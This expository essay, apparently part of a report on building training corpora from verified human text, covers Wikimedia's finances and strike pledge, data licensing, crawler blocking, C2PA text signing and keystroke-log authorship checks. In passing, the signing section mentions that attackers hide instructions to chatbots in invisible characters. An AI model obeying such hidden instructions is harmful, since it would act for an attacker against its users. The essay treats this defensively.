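*Mining the commons* argues that AI companies have turned a public resource into private raw material and left small donors to pay for the servers. The figures partly support this, since donations still bring in most of the money and bots cause most of the expensive traffic. But the Wikimedia Foundation is not short of money. Its audited accounts (Wikimedia Foundation, 2023) show net assets of $255 million in June 2023, and heise online's *Unionization at Wikimedia* (2026) puts its reserves at almost $300 million,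 enough for nearly a year and a half of spending at the level of its 2024–25 income.

IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026) describes the reaction in December 2026 to an appeal that cited rising hardware costs. The $328 million is the value of the foundation's assets before subtracting what it owes, but it is easy to see why readers objected. Donations could fall because of this kind of resentment as well as because of fewer visits.

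### The editors' strike pledge

On May 20, 2026 the foundation announced that it would disband Community Tech, a team of five engineers and one manager that built tools volunteers had asked for. *Community Tech development team disbanded* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) quotes the foundation's explanation that a central team had caused bottlenecks and delays, and that several teams would now share the work. heise online confirms the layoffs and reports that most of the affected employees were said to be involved in a union that was forming there. The foundation denied that it was trying to break the union and said the six could apply for other posts. Critics replied that it was advertising fewer developer jobs than it was cutting.

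Volunteers responded with a petition whose signatories were willing to take collective action, "up to and including staging an editorial strike", if the union called for it. The petition had about 600 signatures, some 50 of them from administrators, when heise online reported on it, and more than 1,100 by June 25, when *Wikipedia Workers in the UK Move to Unionise Amid Feud Over Sackings* (Sheera, 2026) quoted the pledge.

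The petition had 1,190 signatures when KQED reported on it in July. The signers are less than half a percent of Wikipedia's volunteers, but they would be the hardest to replace. According to the petition, they have made more than 17.5 million edits, or almost 15,000 each.

A strike could damage the text as well as slow its growth. Sheera quotes one signatory who urged others to stop their bots, disable edit filters and, if necessary, let vandals in. Volunteers could do this because they run ClueBot NG and write the filters. A curator who took a snapshot during such a strike would have to recheck the edits from those weeks or leave them out. Volunteers also discussed blocking the foundation's donation banners.

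After the foundation declined to recognise the union voluntarily, its American staff voted 158 to 14 for the union, according to a tally Wiki Workers United (2026) posted in September. In Britain, the two sides could not agree on which staff the union should represent. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) gives November 20 as the expected date of a ruling. The foundation fell out with its most productive volunteers over six jobs soon after a year of record income, so a lack of funds did not start these disputes.

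### Selling text that already exists

Owners who can refuse access earn far more than Wikimedia does. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year, seven times what Wikimedia Enterprise earned from all its customers in 2024–25. Reddit told investors that its data licences were worth a total of $203 million over terms of two to three years. The Wall Street Journal valued the May 2024 agreement between OpenAI and News Corp, the newspaper's parent company, at more than $250 million over five years.

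Licence fees don't always reach the writers. Reddit's users get no share of them, but in November 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book for a three-year training licence and kept the same amount itself. For an 80,000-word book, the full $5,000 comes to about 6 cents a word.

A licence also permits copying without showing that a human wrote the text. Reddit is valuable because its posts are recent and informal, but La Cava and colleagues found machine-written comments there by 2024. A developer who wants human text would have to ask for a contractual warranty that people wrote it, and Reddit could hardly give one for anonymous users.

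Small sites cannot negotiate with Google, so the network company Cloudflare introduced a scheme called pay per crawl in July 2025. A site owner sets a price for each page. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare replies with the price and the web's long-unused "payment required" code. If the crawler repeats the request with a promise to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page, charges the crawler's operator and pays the owner.

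If the price were a tenth of a cent per page, a site with 10,000 pages that 20 companies each crawled once a month would earn $200 a month. That might pay for hosting, but a 750-word article that cost $75 to write would need 75,000 paid crawls to recover its cost. The scheme also depends on crawlers identifying themselves, and the bots that fooled Wikimedia in May 2025 were built to avoid being identified.

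### What new writing would cost

A developer can also pay people to write. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, an American organisation, has for years treated 8 cents a word as the lowest professional rate for short fiction. The table uses that rate and a round 10 cents, and assumes a full-time writer finishes 1,000 words a day, 230 days a year.

| Tokens | Words | Cost at 8 cents a word | Cost at 10 cents a word | Writers needed for one year |
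|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 7.5 million | $600,000 | $750,000 | 33 |
| 1 billion | 750 million | $60 million | $75 million | 3,300 |
| 1 trillion | 750 billion | $60 billion | $75 billion | 3.3 million |

These estimates are low. At 10 cents a word, the writer in the example would earn $23,000 a year, too little to attract most professionals in rich countries. The table also leaves out the cost of editing, research, and making sure that the writers don't use a chatbot.

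Nobody is likely to commission a pretraining corpus at these prices. Kang and colleagues projected a mixture that includes 67 to 133 billion tokens of untouched web text, and writing even that part from scratch would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. English Wikipedia, which volunteers wrote for free, has up to 14 billion tokens and would cost about $1 billion to commission, or five times the Wikimedia Foundation's yearly income.

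Commissioning ten million tokens is affordable, though, and could matter a great deal for a language with little text online. It also lets a curator choose the subjects and writers.

### Who loses when sites close

Website owners tell crawlers what they may copy in a file called robots.txt. The file lists particular crawlers and the parts of the site each should avoid. It is only a request, and some crawlers ignore it, according to the foundation's slides on bot traffic.

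The best-known count of restricted training data is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. They examined 14,000 web domains that supplied three large training datasets. In about a year, site owners had used robots.txt to restrict at least 5 percent of all tokens in C4, one of these datasets, and 28 percent of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service, which crawlers cannot easily read, restricted 45 percent of C4.

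Restrictions have spread since then, most visibly among news publishers. Around the start of 2026, the marketing company BuzzStream found that 79 of 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one crawler that collects training data. This doesn't show how much of the whole web blocks such crawlers, because news publishers have more reason to do so than most sites.

Some owners now block web archives too, because AI companies could take their pages from the archives. Reddit cut off most of the Internet Archive's access in August 2025. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, counted 241 news sites in nine countries that blocked at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers. The American publisher USA Today Co. owned most of these sites. Captures made before a block can survive, but a page published afterwards may have no independent copy to prove its date.

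These blocks hurt public researchers more than large companies. If a newspaper blocks Common Crawl, its articles disappear from the free snapshots that universities use, while a company with a licence still receives them directly. A volunteer like Robyn Speer, who lost cheap access to Twitter and Reddit, has no such alternative. Owners have a reasonable case for blocking, because a free archive that companies can also copy makes a paid licence harder to sell.

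Researchers fare better under copyright law than in the market, at least in Europe. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy text for data mining if they have lawful access to it and the owner has not opted out. Universities and other research organisations may do so for scientific research even if the owner objects. They also need lawful access, so the right is little help with articles behind a paywall the university hasn't paid for. In the United States, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book.

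Wikimedia has tried to limit heavy users without shutting out small ones. In March 2026, Tweed (2026) announced limits in *New global API rate limits* on how quickly programs may request data from any Wikimedia site. Such limits have also frustrated volunteers who write tools for the projects. In June the foundation raised Enterprise's free allowance from 5,000 to 50,000 single-article requests a month (Wikimedia, *Tech News 2026*, 2026). Fetching seven million English articles at that rate would take almost 12 years, but a free account can also download 30 snapshots a month, each of which can cover a whole edition.

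### Whether payment helps volunteers or drives them away

Supporters of payment can point to costs that volunteers never covered, such as buying servers, blocking abusive bots and maintaining the software. AI companies can afford to contribute more towards these than an ordinary reader can. An op-ed in The Signpost (2026) proposed spending 25 percent of donations on the community. A quarter of the $164 million in cash contributions the foundation received in 2022–23 would be $41 million. Divided among 280,000 volunteers, that is about $146 each a year, which would be trivial as wages. The money would achieve much more if the foundation spent it on tools, access to paywalled sources, or teams like Community Tech.

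Paying people, however, may change why they contribute. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the economists Gneezy and Rustichini sent Israeli school students to collect donations for charity. Students who received a 1 percent commission collected about a third less than unpaid students. Those who received 10 percent collected more than the 1 percent group, but still slightly less than unpaid students. Collecting donations for an afternoon is very different from editing an encyclopedia for ten years, but $146 a year seems closer to the 1 percent commission than to the 10 percent one.

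Recognition seems safer than pay. Gallus (2017) gave a symbolic award to randomly chosen newcomers on German Wikipedia, and recipients were about 20 percent more likely than those without the award to still be editing the next month. Paying by the article would attract people who want the money more than the encyclopedia, much as DMOZ's listings attracted spammers. Volunteers can also object when someone else makes money from their unpaid work, as some did when Stack Overflow sold access to their answers.

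On this evidence, AI companies' money would do the most good if it covered the costs around volunteers' writing and left volunteers in control of the text. Paid writers could work on a separate collection, in languages and subjects with few volunteers to displace. Buyers of that collection would need to know who submitted each text and whether anyone had altered it since.

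## Signing text with cryptography

A digital signature shows which key approved a text and whether anyone has altered the text since. The publisher keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key with everyone. Its software hashes the text and combines the hash with the private key to make the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key.

In a small example of RSA, a signature method from the 1970s, the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the hash of an article is 4.

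- To sign, the publisher raises the hash to the power of 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. 4^7 is 16,384, which leaves 16, so the signature is 16.
- To check, a reader raises the signature to the power of 3 and takes the remainder in the same way. 16^3 is 4,096, which leaves 4, the same as the hash.

If someone changes the article so that its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, and the mismatch exposes the change. A forger could work out the private key in this example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of at least 617 digits, too long to factor by any published method.

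A public key doesn't show who owns it, so the publisher gets a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority states that the key belongs to a named holder. The authority signs the certificate with its own key, which may have a certificate from a higher authority. A reader's software follows this chain until it reaches an authority on its trust list, the set of authorities it accepts in advance.

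### A news article in C2PA

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Its format, also called C2PA, stores a file's origin and edits in a signed record called a manifest. Suppose a newspaper publishes a 3,000-character report on a bridge closure. Under version 2.3 of the technical specification, which C2PA (2026) released in January, the newspaper's publishing software would make a manifest in four steps:

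1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the article. One has to record that the software created the article or opened an existing one, and another has to contain a hash of the content.
2. It lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each, so that nobody can swap one for another later.
3. It signs the claim with the private key and attaches the certificates.
4. It can also get a signed timestamp for a hash of the signature from a timestamping service.

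A validator is the program that checks manifests for a reader. It hashes the article and the assertions again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. It then checks the signature, the dates on the certificate and the chain of authorities. It may also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate, which means withdrawing it early, for example because the signing key was stolen.

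In C2PA, a manifest is valid if its signature is intact and its certificate was in date. It is trusted only if the certificate also traces back to an authority on the trust list. The distinction matters because anyone can make their own certificate and sign anything with it.

If the newspaper later corrects "Tuesday" to "Wednesday", its software makes a new manifest that names the first version as its parent. A curator could follow these links to record how newspapers correct mistakes.

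### What a valid signature proves

The manifest shows that somebody with access to the private key signed this exact article. With a timestamp, it also shows that the signature existed by a certain time. It doesn't show that the bridge is closed or that a person wrote the report. If the reporter had pasted in a chatbot's answer, every check would have given the same result.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes an image with a valid manifest that credits a human author, although a watermark in the same image marks it as AI-generated. A manifest can also mislead by omission, because a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded, such as a model rewriting the reporter's draft (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026). In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that trust in the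 content depends on trust in the signer. They work for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, so people close to the standard also hold this view.

A trusted C2PA manifest may identify a newspaper's publishing software but not the reporter. Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA has intended its own trust list for certificates issued to hardware and software, and that version removed named people from the information attached to assertions. Validators can let users add other authorities, so a curator could draw up a separate list of publishers whose AI rules it has checked. Version 2.0 also dropped the standard statement about whether the owner allows AI training, so a curator has to record permission separately.

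The signature may not cover the whole file, because a signer can leave some metadata out of the hash. The specification gives an unverified user name as an example. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location stored in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a validator displayed the false location without warning. Someone could change an author's name in an unprotected field just as easily.

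### How to attach a manifest to text

People usually share a photograph as a file with the manifest inside it, but they often copy the words they want from a text and paste them elsewhere, which leaves the manifest behind. PDFs, Office documents and e-books can hold a manifest too, but most text on the web is not in these formats.

Version 2.3 of C2PA added a way to embed a manifest in plain text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors. A selector normally follows a visible character and changes how it looks, for example by turning a plain heart into a coloured emoji. A byte has 256 possible values, so C2PA assigns a selector to each value and writes the manifest as a string of selectors at the end of the text.

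Constable and Hadley (2026) argue that the scheme breaks the Unicode standard's rules for variation selectors in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for Unicode's technical committee. They think the scheme is unlikely to disrupt text search or display. But Unicode has already deprecated or abandoned several similar uses of invisible characters, and software that strictly follows its rules would have reason to delete these characters.

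Version 2.4, from April 2026, has two more methods, according to the software documentation of Encypher, which helped write the text specification and sells signing services. In source code and other structured text, the signer puts a block between fixed markers inside a comment, which the computer ignores when running the program. In a web page, the signer puts the manifest or a link to it in the page's header.

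The block and the header can both point to an external manifest stored on a server. In an example from writerslogic's *c2pa-structured-text*, a comment of about 100 characters gives the address of a one-line program's manifest. C2PA also describes searchable repositories of manifests for formats that cannot hold them. The link takes up little room in the text, but the curator has to save a copy of the manifest before the server disappears.

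### What the invisible characters add

Most text on the web uses UTF-8, an encoding that gives common English letters one byte each and rarer characters up to four. Sixteen of the variation selectors take three bytes each and the other 240 take four. If all byte values in the manifest are equally common, each byte becomes on average

(16 × 3 + 240 × 4) / 256 = 3.94 bytes.

A 2 kB manifest therefore adds about 7.9 kB to the newspaper's 3 kB article. The other methods add much less. A manifest stored inside a comment or web page is written in ordinary letters and digits, which makes it about a third longer.

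| Method | Added to the article | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 7.9 kB | 10.9 kB |
| Manifest in a comment or page header | 2.7 kB | 5.7 kB |
| Link to an external manifest | 0.1 kB | 3.1 kB, plus 2 kB on a server |

Many manifests will be larger than 2 kB because the specification requires the signer to include its own certificate and every intermediate certificate. A timestamp can add several kilobytes more.

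Besides taking up storage, the invisible characters would add many tokens to the training data if a developer left them in. The article has about 500 words, or 670 tokens. Its 2,000 invisible characters could become between 2,000 and almost 7,900 tokens, depending on the tokenizer. They would then make up 75 to 92 percent of the article's tokens and teach the model nothing useful.

### Which steps remove the signature

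Encypher says the invisible characters persist through copying and pasting, but its documentation gives no test results. Even if they do, a person who copies only the second paragraph leaves them behind, because they sit at the end of the text. Copying only the last paragraph may include them, but the hash covers the whole article, so it won't match. Links in a page's header are lost whenever someone copies the words in the ordinary way.

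Unicode allows two ways to write "é", as a single character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and many programs normalise text by converting it all to one form. This changes the bytes of the visible letters, so the hash no longer matches unless the signer and the validator both normalise the text before hashing it. The four standard normalisation forms leave variation selectors in place, though a stricter one for comparing names deletes them.

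Preparing text for training does the most damage to signatures. Extraction programs keep the main text of a web page and discard its header and comments, including any manifest or link to one there. They may keep the invisible characters that encode a manifest but delete the character that marks where it begins, because Unicode puts that character in a different category. Some websites also remove invisible characters because attackers use them to hide instructions to chatbots.

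A curator can avoid most of these losses by checking signatures before cleaning the text. The curator would save the original file with its manifest, validate the manifest, record the result in a separate table, and only then extract the text for training. This works for files that come directly from a publisher, but not for an article that somebody has copied into a forum post, because the manifest is probably already missing or broken.

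### Whether signing can scale

Computation is the easy part of signing and verifying text. An ordinary processor core can check roughly 10,000 signatures a second. A hundred cores could check a crawl of 2.7 billion pages in under four hours, assuming each page's manifest contains five signatures to check, including those on certificates. Running a detector on every page would take far longer. A newspaper could sign a day's articles in less than a second, and a hash tree would let a single signature cover them all.

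Key management is harder. The Wikimedia Foundation, for example, could sign every new Wikipedia revision with one key on its servers. That would prove that Wikipedia published the revision but would add little to a timestamped hash of the dump. Showing which editor approved each change would require about 280,000 volunteers to have their own keys. If 2 percent of them lost a key each year, the foundation would have to replace about 15 a day. Each time, someone would have to check that the request came from the editor and not from someone trying to take over the account.

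A bad signature can also keep passing validation after its certificate is revoked. Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues show that one of Adobe's validators still reported the signature as valid more than six months later. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

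C2PA makes online revocation checks optional because a query can reveal which file a reader is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend downloading complete lists of revoked certificates instead, which would reveal much less. A curator who checks millions of files does not have this privacy problem and could check every certificate.

Validators can disagree partly because C2PA (2025) defines what they must do but not how developers should build them. C2PA also runs a product certification programme, but according to Golaszewski and colleagues it involves no technical review. They conclude that C2PA isn't ready for uses such as journalism or legal evidence. One of them, Neal Krawetz, is a prominent critic of C2PA, as the blogger Goedecke notes, but the team's altered files are strong evidence whatever its members' views. C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3 but none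 in 2.4. A curator would do best to choose one validator and publish its version and settings with the corpus.

A manifest survives transit only if the companies handling the file preserve it, and they have little to gain from doing so. Goedecke reports that Facebook removes the manifest from images sent as messages. Keeping it would require storing tens or hundreds of extra kilobytes per image. Text manifests are smaller, but adding 8 kB increases the size of a short post by a far greater proportion than that of a photograph.

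Adoption is the hardest part to measure. C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of its format. That figure counts organisations, most of which may sign only images or video, not signed texts. Anyone could estimate the number of signed texts by searching a Common Crawl snapshot for the fixed markers of each text method. The search would have to cover the original web pages, because the extracted text no longer contains the links.

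Publishing software could raise the number quickly. WordPress, for example, runs a large share of the world's websites. In *Content Provenance experiment (C2PA 2.3 §A.7 text authentication)*, a contributor, erik-sv (2026), proposed adding text signing to one of WordPress's AI projects. WordPress had not accepted the proposal two months later, in May 2026.

### Why HTTPS and DKIM spread but PGP did not

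Earlier uses of signatures suggest what would make people adopt them for text. HTTPS, the secure version of the protocol that delivers web pages, uses signed certificates to show that a browser has reached the right website. The share of pages that Firefox loaded over HTTPS rose from roughly 40 percent in late 2015 to roughly 80 percent by 2020. During those years, the non-profit Let's Encrypt began giving out free certificates, with software that requested and renewed them automatically. Browsers also began labelling sites without HTTPS "not secure", which gave their owners a reason to switch.

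HTTPS alone does not prove where a saved page came from. Once the connection is open, the browser and the website protect the page with a shared key. The reader could have used that key to forge a copy, so the record of the connection would not convince anyone else.

DKIM, a standard for signing email, is a closer precedent because the signature stays with the message. The sender's mail server signs each message, and the public key is published in the internet's directory of domain names. Most people who send signed email have never heard of DKIM. Since February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use it and may reject their messages if they don't.

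Emails signed with DKIM can also change slightly in transit. DKIM's "relaxed" setting ignores differences in spacing, so a server that adjusts the spacing does not break the signature. Mailing lists that add a line at the bottom often still break it. A similar setting for articles could ignore spacing and the two ways of encoding "é", but the signature would still fail on an excerpt.

PGP, which Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, lets people sign and encrypt their email. Users have to create their keys, keep them safe, exchange them and decide whose to trust. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP, and only a third succeeded. Some software developers and journalists still use PGP, but it never became common in ordinary email.

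HTTPS and DKIM probably needed both automatic software and pressure from browsers and email providers to spread. There is no similar pressure yet to sign human text. Constable and Hadley suggest that the EU AI Act's rule on marking synthetic text may have encouraged C2PA's plain-text scheme. That rule gives AI companies a reason to sign their models' output, but it doesn't encourage newspapers to sign their reporters' writing.

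A corpus doesn't need the whole web to adopt signing. A developer who licenses text could require signatures in the contract and pay only for files with valid ones. If 1,000 publishers each signed 50 articles of 600 words a day, they would supply about 15 billion tokens a year, more than English Wikipedia contains. Reaching 1,000 publishers through contracts seems much easier than persuading millions of bloggers to manage signing keys.

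### Keeping old signatures checkable

Certificates expire, often within a few years, while a corpus may be in use for decades. Golaszewski and colleagues give the example of a signed image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's secretary of state. It passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

A trusted timestamp is supposed to prevent this. If it shows that the newspaper signed the bridge report while its certificate was valid, a validator can accept the signature after the certificate expires. If a thief steals the key and the authority revokes the certificate from that date, articles with earlier timestamps remain acceptable. A curator should therefore reject signed text that has no timestamp, or add one before the certificate expires.

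Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can replace a timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An honest timestamping service certifies only the current time, so the attacker could make old text look newer but could not make new text look older. This is a small threat to an archive of text from before ChatGPT, but a larger one to a test set that must contain newly written text.

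Signature algorithms can also fail. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, in the first half of 2027.

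The announcement does not show whether C2PA signatures are at risk. C2PA version 2.3 accepts certificates signed with RSA or either of two types of elliptic-curve signature, none of which is designed to resist quantum computers. If one of them were broken, a forger could sign a new article in the newspaper's name and might also be able to forge a timestamp from 2026 for it.

Hashes are probably safer. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, builds its signatures entirely from hash functions and can use SHA-256, so a serious weakness in SHA-256 would presumably have affected SLH-DSA too.

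Curators can use timestamps to protect old signatures. In 2027 a curator could put every signed article, with its manifest and certificates, into a hash tree and get a post-quantum timestamp for the top hash. Someone who learned to forge RSA signatures in 2030 could still produce a fake article dated 2026, but could not add it to the 2027 tree. The curator would have to repeat the process whenever the newest algorithm began to look weak, before forgers could exploit it.

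Replacing the signatures themselves would make manifests much larger. A manifest with two certificates contains at least three signatures and two public keys. Together these take up about 0.3 kB with elliptic curves and 9.9 kB with the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. The newspaper's 2 kB manifest would grow to about 11.5 kB, and writing it in invisible characters would add 45 kB to a 3 kB article. A link to an external manifest would still add about 100 bytes.

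On December 2, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption and to build systems that let them replace one algorithm with another (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). For a corpus, that means storing the algorithm's name beside every signature and hash, and keeping the original files so that a curator can hash them again with a new algorithm.

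## Proving that a person wrote the signed text

A valid signature may lead to a real person, but it does not show that this person wrote the text. Requiring names does not seem to stop people from submitting a chatbot's work. University applicants sign their essays and have a lot to lose, yet *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that many submit machine-written ones. A curator therefore needs evidence of how people wrote their texts, or a way to deter cheating.

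### Paid writers who use chatbots

Research on paid online workers suggests how often people outsource their writing. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise a text. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people on two platforms about drones and recorded their keystrokes, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use if someone copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. On Prolific, a platform popular with academics, 8 percent of participants met at least one of these criteria, compared with 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk.

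Asking people not to use AI may help. None of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked appeared to use it, but only four of the 50 in the ordinary survey did, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin tried disabling copy and paste. Suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5 percent, and 29.4 percent of the responses were now useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

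*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar result on Prolific, where about 9 percent of 928 participants outsourced answers between May and July 2025 despite measures to deter them. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little sign of chatbots at most survey companies but flagged about 16 percent of responses at one. Prolific paid for that study and built its detection tool. The tool looks for chatbots that complete a survey, so it may miss people who paste in single answers.

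Researchers sometimes keep text in their datasets that they suspect was written with AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom admitted using AI to fill in the survey. Of the 100 who had collected free text from online workers, 44 had noticed AI use. Most of the 44 excluded the affected answers, but 14 percent kept them without marking them. Training machine-learning models was a goal for 38 of the 100, so some of this text has probably entered training sets as human writing.

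A named professional who writes articles has more to lose by using a chatbot than someone who earns $1.25 for a five-minute survey, but the chatbot also saves the professional much more time. These rates are therefore a reason to be cautious about cheap, anonymous text, but they may not hold for every paid corpus.

### Records of the writing

A revision history keeps saved versions of a document, and a keystroke log records each key press and its time. Grammarly Authorship, a tool released in 2024, labels passages as typed, pasted or AI-generated and can replay the writing session. Turnitin's Clarity records typing, revisions, pasting and time spent, according to Evisions' *Heat Index Issue 117*. Writers have to switch on such tools before they begin. Thibault and Sorokin (2024) point out in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments* that nobody can extract a keystroke log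 from a finished text.

Evisions objects that a log only shows whether a student typed the text. A corpus curator mostly wants to know whether the writer composed it, and typing habits give some evidence of that. People who compose tend to pause before sentences, go back, and delete text, while people who copy type more evenly from beginning to end. In one experiment, paid workers composed 500 essays and other workers retyped them. The composers deleted about 115 words per essay and the copyists about 17. A classifier that used such differences was right 99 percent of the time.

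Those copyists had no reason to disguise their copying. *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports harder tests. Students answered questions unaided, then either typed out ChatGPT's answers or reworded them while typing. The results use the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most cheating and most of its accusations are correct. The two best classifiers reached about 97 percent on people whose typing was not in the training data, but that figure includes two datasets without any AI text. They reached about 91 percent on retyped ChatGPT answers and 76 percent on reworded ones. When the training and test data came from different datasets, their scores ranged from 63 to 88 percent.

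Mehta and colleagues also wrote a program that produced fake logs, with a real person's usual key timings and occasional backspaces. More than 93 percent of the fakes fooled those two classifiers. After retraining on the fakes, the classifiers detected all of them, but a curator cannot retrain classifiers on fakes made by a method that nobody has discovered.

Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, proposes a signal that should be harder to fake. People composing text tend to pause longer before difficult wording, so Condrey measures the correlation between the length of each pause and the complexity of what follows. The correlation is typically between 0.35 and 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. A classifier that combined an approximation of this measure with six other features had an AUC of 0.83, meaning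 it would rank a random genuine log above a random copied or forged one 83 percent of the time. Condrey works for Writerslogic, which develops authorship software and may benefit from a strong result, but even this one is too weak for automatic decisions.

Text that mixes human and AI writing is even harder to verify. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) analysed 1,447 sessions in which people could accept suggestions from GPT-3. The average suggestion was 68 characters long, about twice the length of the writers' own bursts of typing, and 93 percent of the AI's characters remained in the final text. But a classifier that used only timing struggled to tell sessions with more AI text from those with little or none. It almost perfectly recognised simulated sessions in which someone pasted in a nearly complete text and made small changes, and it wrongly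 flagged only one of the 1,447 real sessions.

Davalos and Zhang consider this a good result for schools that allow some AI help, but it is a poor one for a strict corpus because the sessions the classifier cannot separate include a lot of AI-edited text. A text editor with built-in AI can record every suggestion the writer accepts, but it cannot detect the use of a chatbot on the writer's phone.

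A log made at home also needs evidence that a person pressed the keys. *Humanly* (2026) presents a writing environment that records how people work with AI, and tests the environment's typing detector by having OpenAI's Codex agent operate the editor. Mehta and colleagues assume that students cannot tamper with the logging software, which is reasonable in an exam room but much less so on a writer's own computer.

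Even retyping AI-written text by hand saves a cheat a lot of time. Retyping a 750-word article at 40 words a minute takes about 19 minutes. Writing it takes six hours at the rate assumed in "Who pays for human text and who may copy it", which is 1,000 words per eight-hour day. Adding believable pauses and corrections might double or triple the retyping time, but that is still under an hour. Keystroke logs are good at catching lazy cheating, but a determined cheat can still profit.

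### What a log reveals about its writer

A full log records the writer's deleted sentences, abandoned opinions, and working hours. It can also identify the writer. Mehta and colleagues cite research in which 100 key presses were enough to identify one person among 1,000. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) presents this as a way for examiners to catch someone sitting a test for another person, but identification is a serious risk for a writer who uses a pseudonym.

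Condrey suggests storing only the timing and rounding each interval down to a multiple of 5 milliseconds. The rounding changes a one-second pause by less than 0.5 percent, but a 100-millisecond gap between keys by up to 5 percent. It therefore preserves the long pauses that indicate composing better than the fine rhythm that identifies a person. Condrey projects the privacy gain but has not measured it.

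A curator could also check a log once, record the result and delete the log. This protects the writer better, but leaves nothing to re-examine if someone discovers a new kind of forgery. As a compromise, writers could keep their own logs and give the curator only a timestamped hash. A writer who faced an accusation could then produce the log and show that nobody had changed it since the timestamp.

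### One credential per person

A personhood credential is a digital token that shows its holder is a distinct real person without revealing who. Adler and colleagues set out the idea in a 2024 paper. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without showing which one.

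The holder's software can combine a secret number with the website's name and hash the result to make a pseudonym. A website always receives the same pseudonym for the same person, so its operator can refuse a second account. Other websites receive different pseudonyms, and their operators cannot tell that these belong to one person. World ID, probably the best-known system, works roughly like this. A device photographs each applicant's irises to check that the person has not registered before. More than 10 million people had registered by 2025, but the iris scans have brought legal trouble. In March 2024, for example, Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting data there.

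Such credentials would help most where a few people run many accounts. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) estimates that 33 to 56.4 percent of accounts in two Mechanical Turk studies probably belonged to people who controlled several. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 40.8 percent of Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, while no Prolific participants did.

A credential that limits each person to one account would not control what that person submits. Suppose a spammer has 1,000 accounts and posts ten generated texts a day from each. Requiring the credential would leave the spammer with one account, but that account could still post all 10,000 texts each day unless the site also limited submissions. Under arXiv's limit of two a month, the spammer could submit only 24 texts a year, though a model could write all 24. If a fifth of contributors submitted as much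 as they were allowed and used a chatbot every time, a fifth or more of the corpus could be synthetic.

People can also rent out their credentials, and might get one from each of several issuers. Credentials still make bans more effective, because a cheat cannot simply open a new account. For a corpus, effective bans matter more than proof that the contributor exists.

### Declarations and the Caine Prize

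The Authors Guild's Human Authored mark relies on the author's word. Readers can look up certified books in a public database, but a false declaration will embarrass its author only if someone finds evidence against it. A dispute over the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing shows how hard it can be to find such evidence after a text is finished.

Simbarashe Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean author, won the Caine Prize in October for the short story "The Blue Fighter". The Atlantic then reported that Pangram had classified all of the story as AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI. Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, reports that some people on social media asked whether such accusations unfairly target Black authors.

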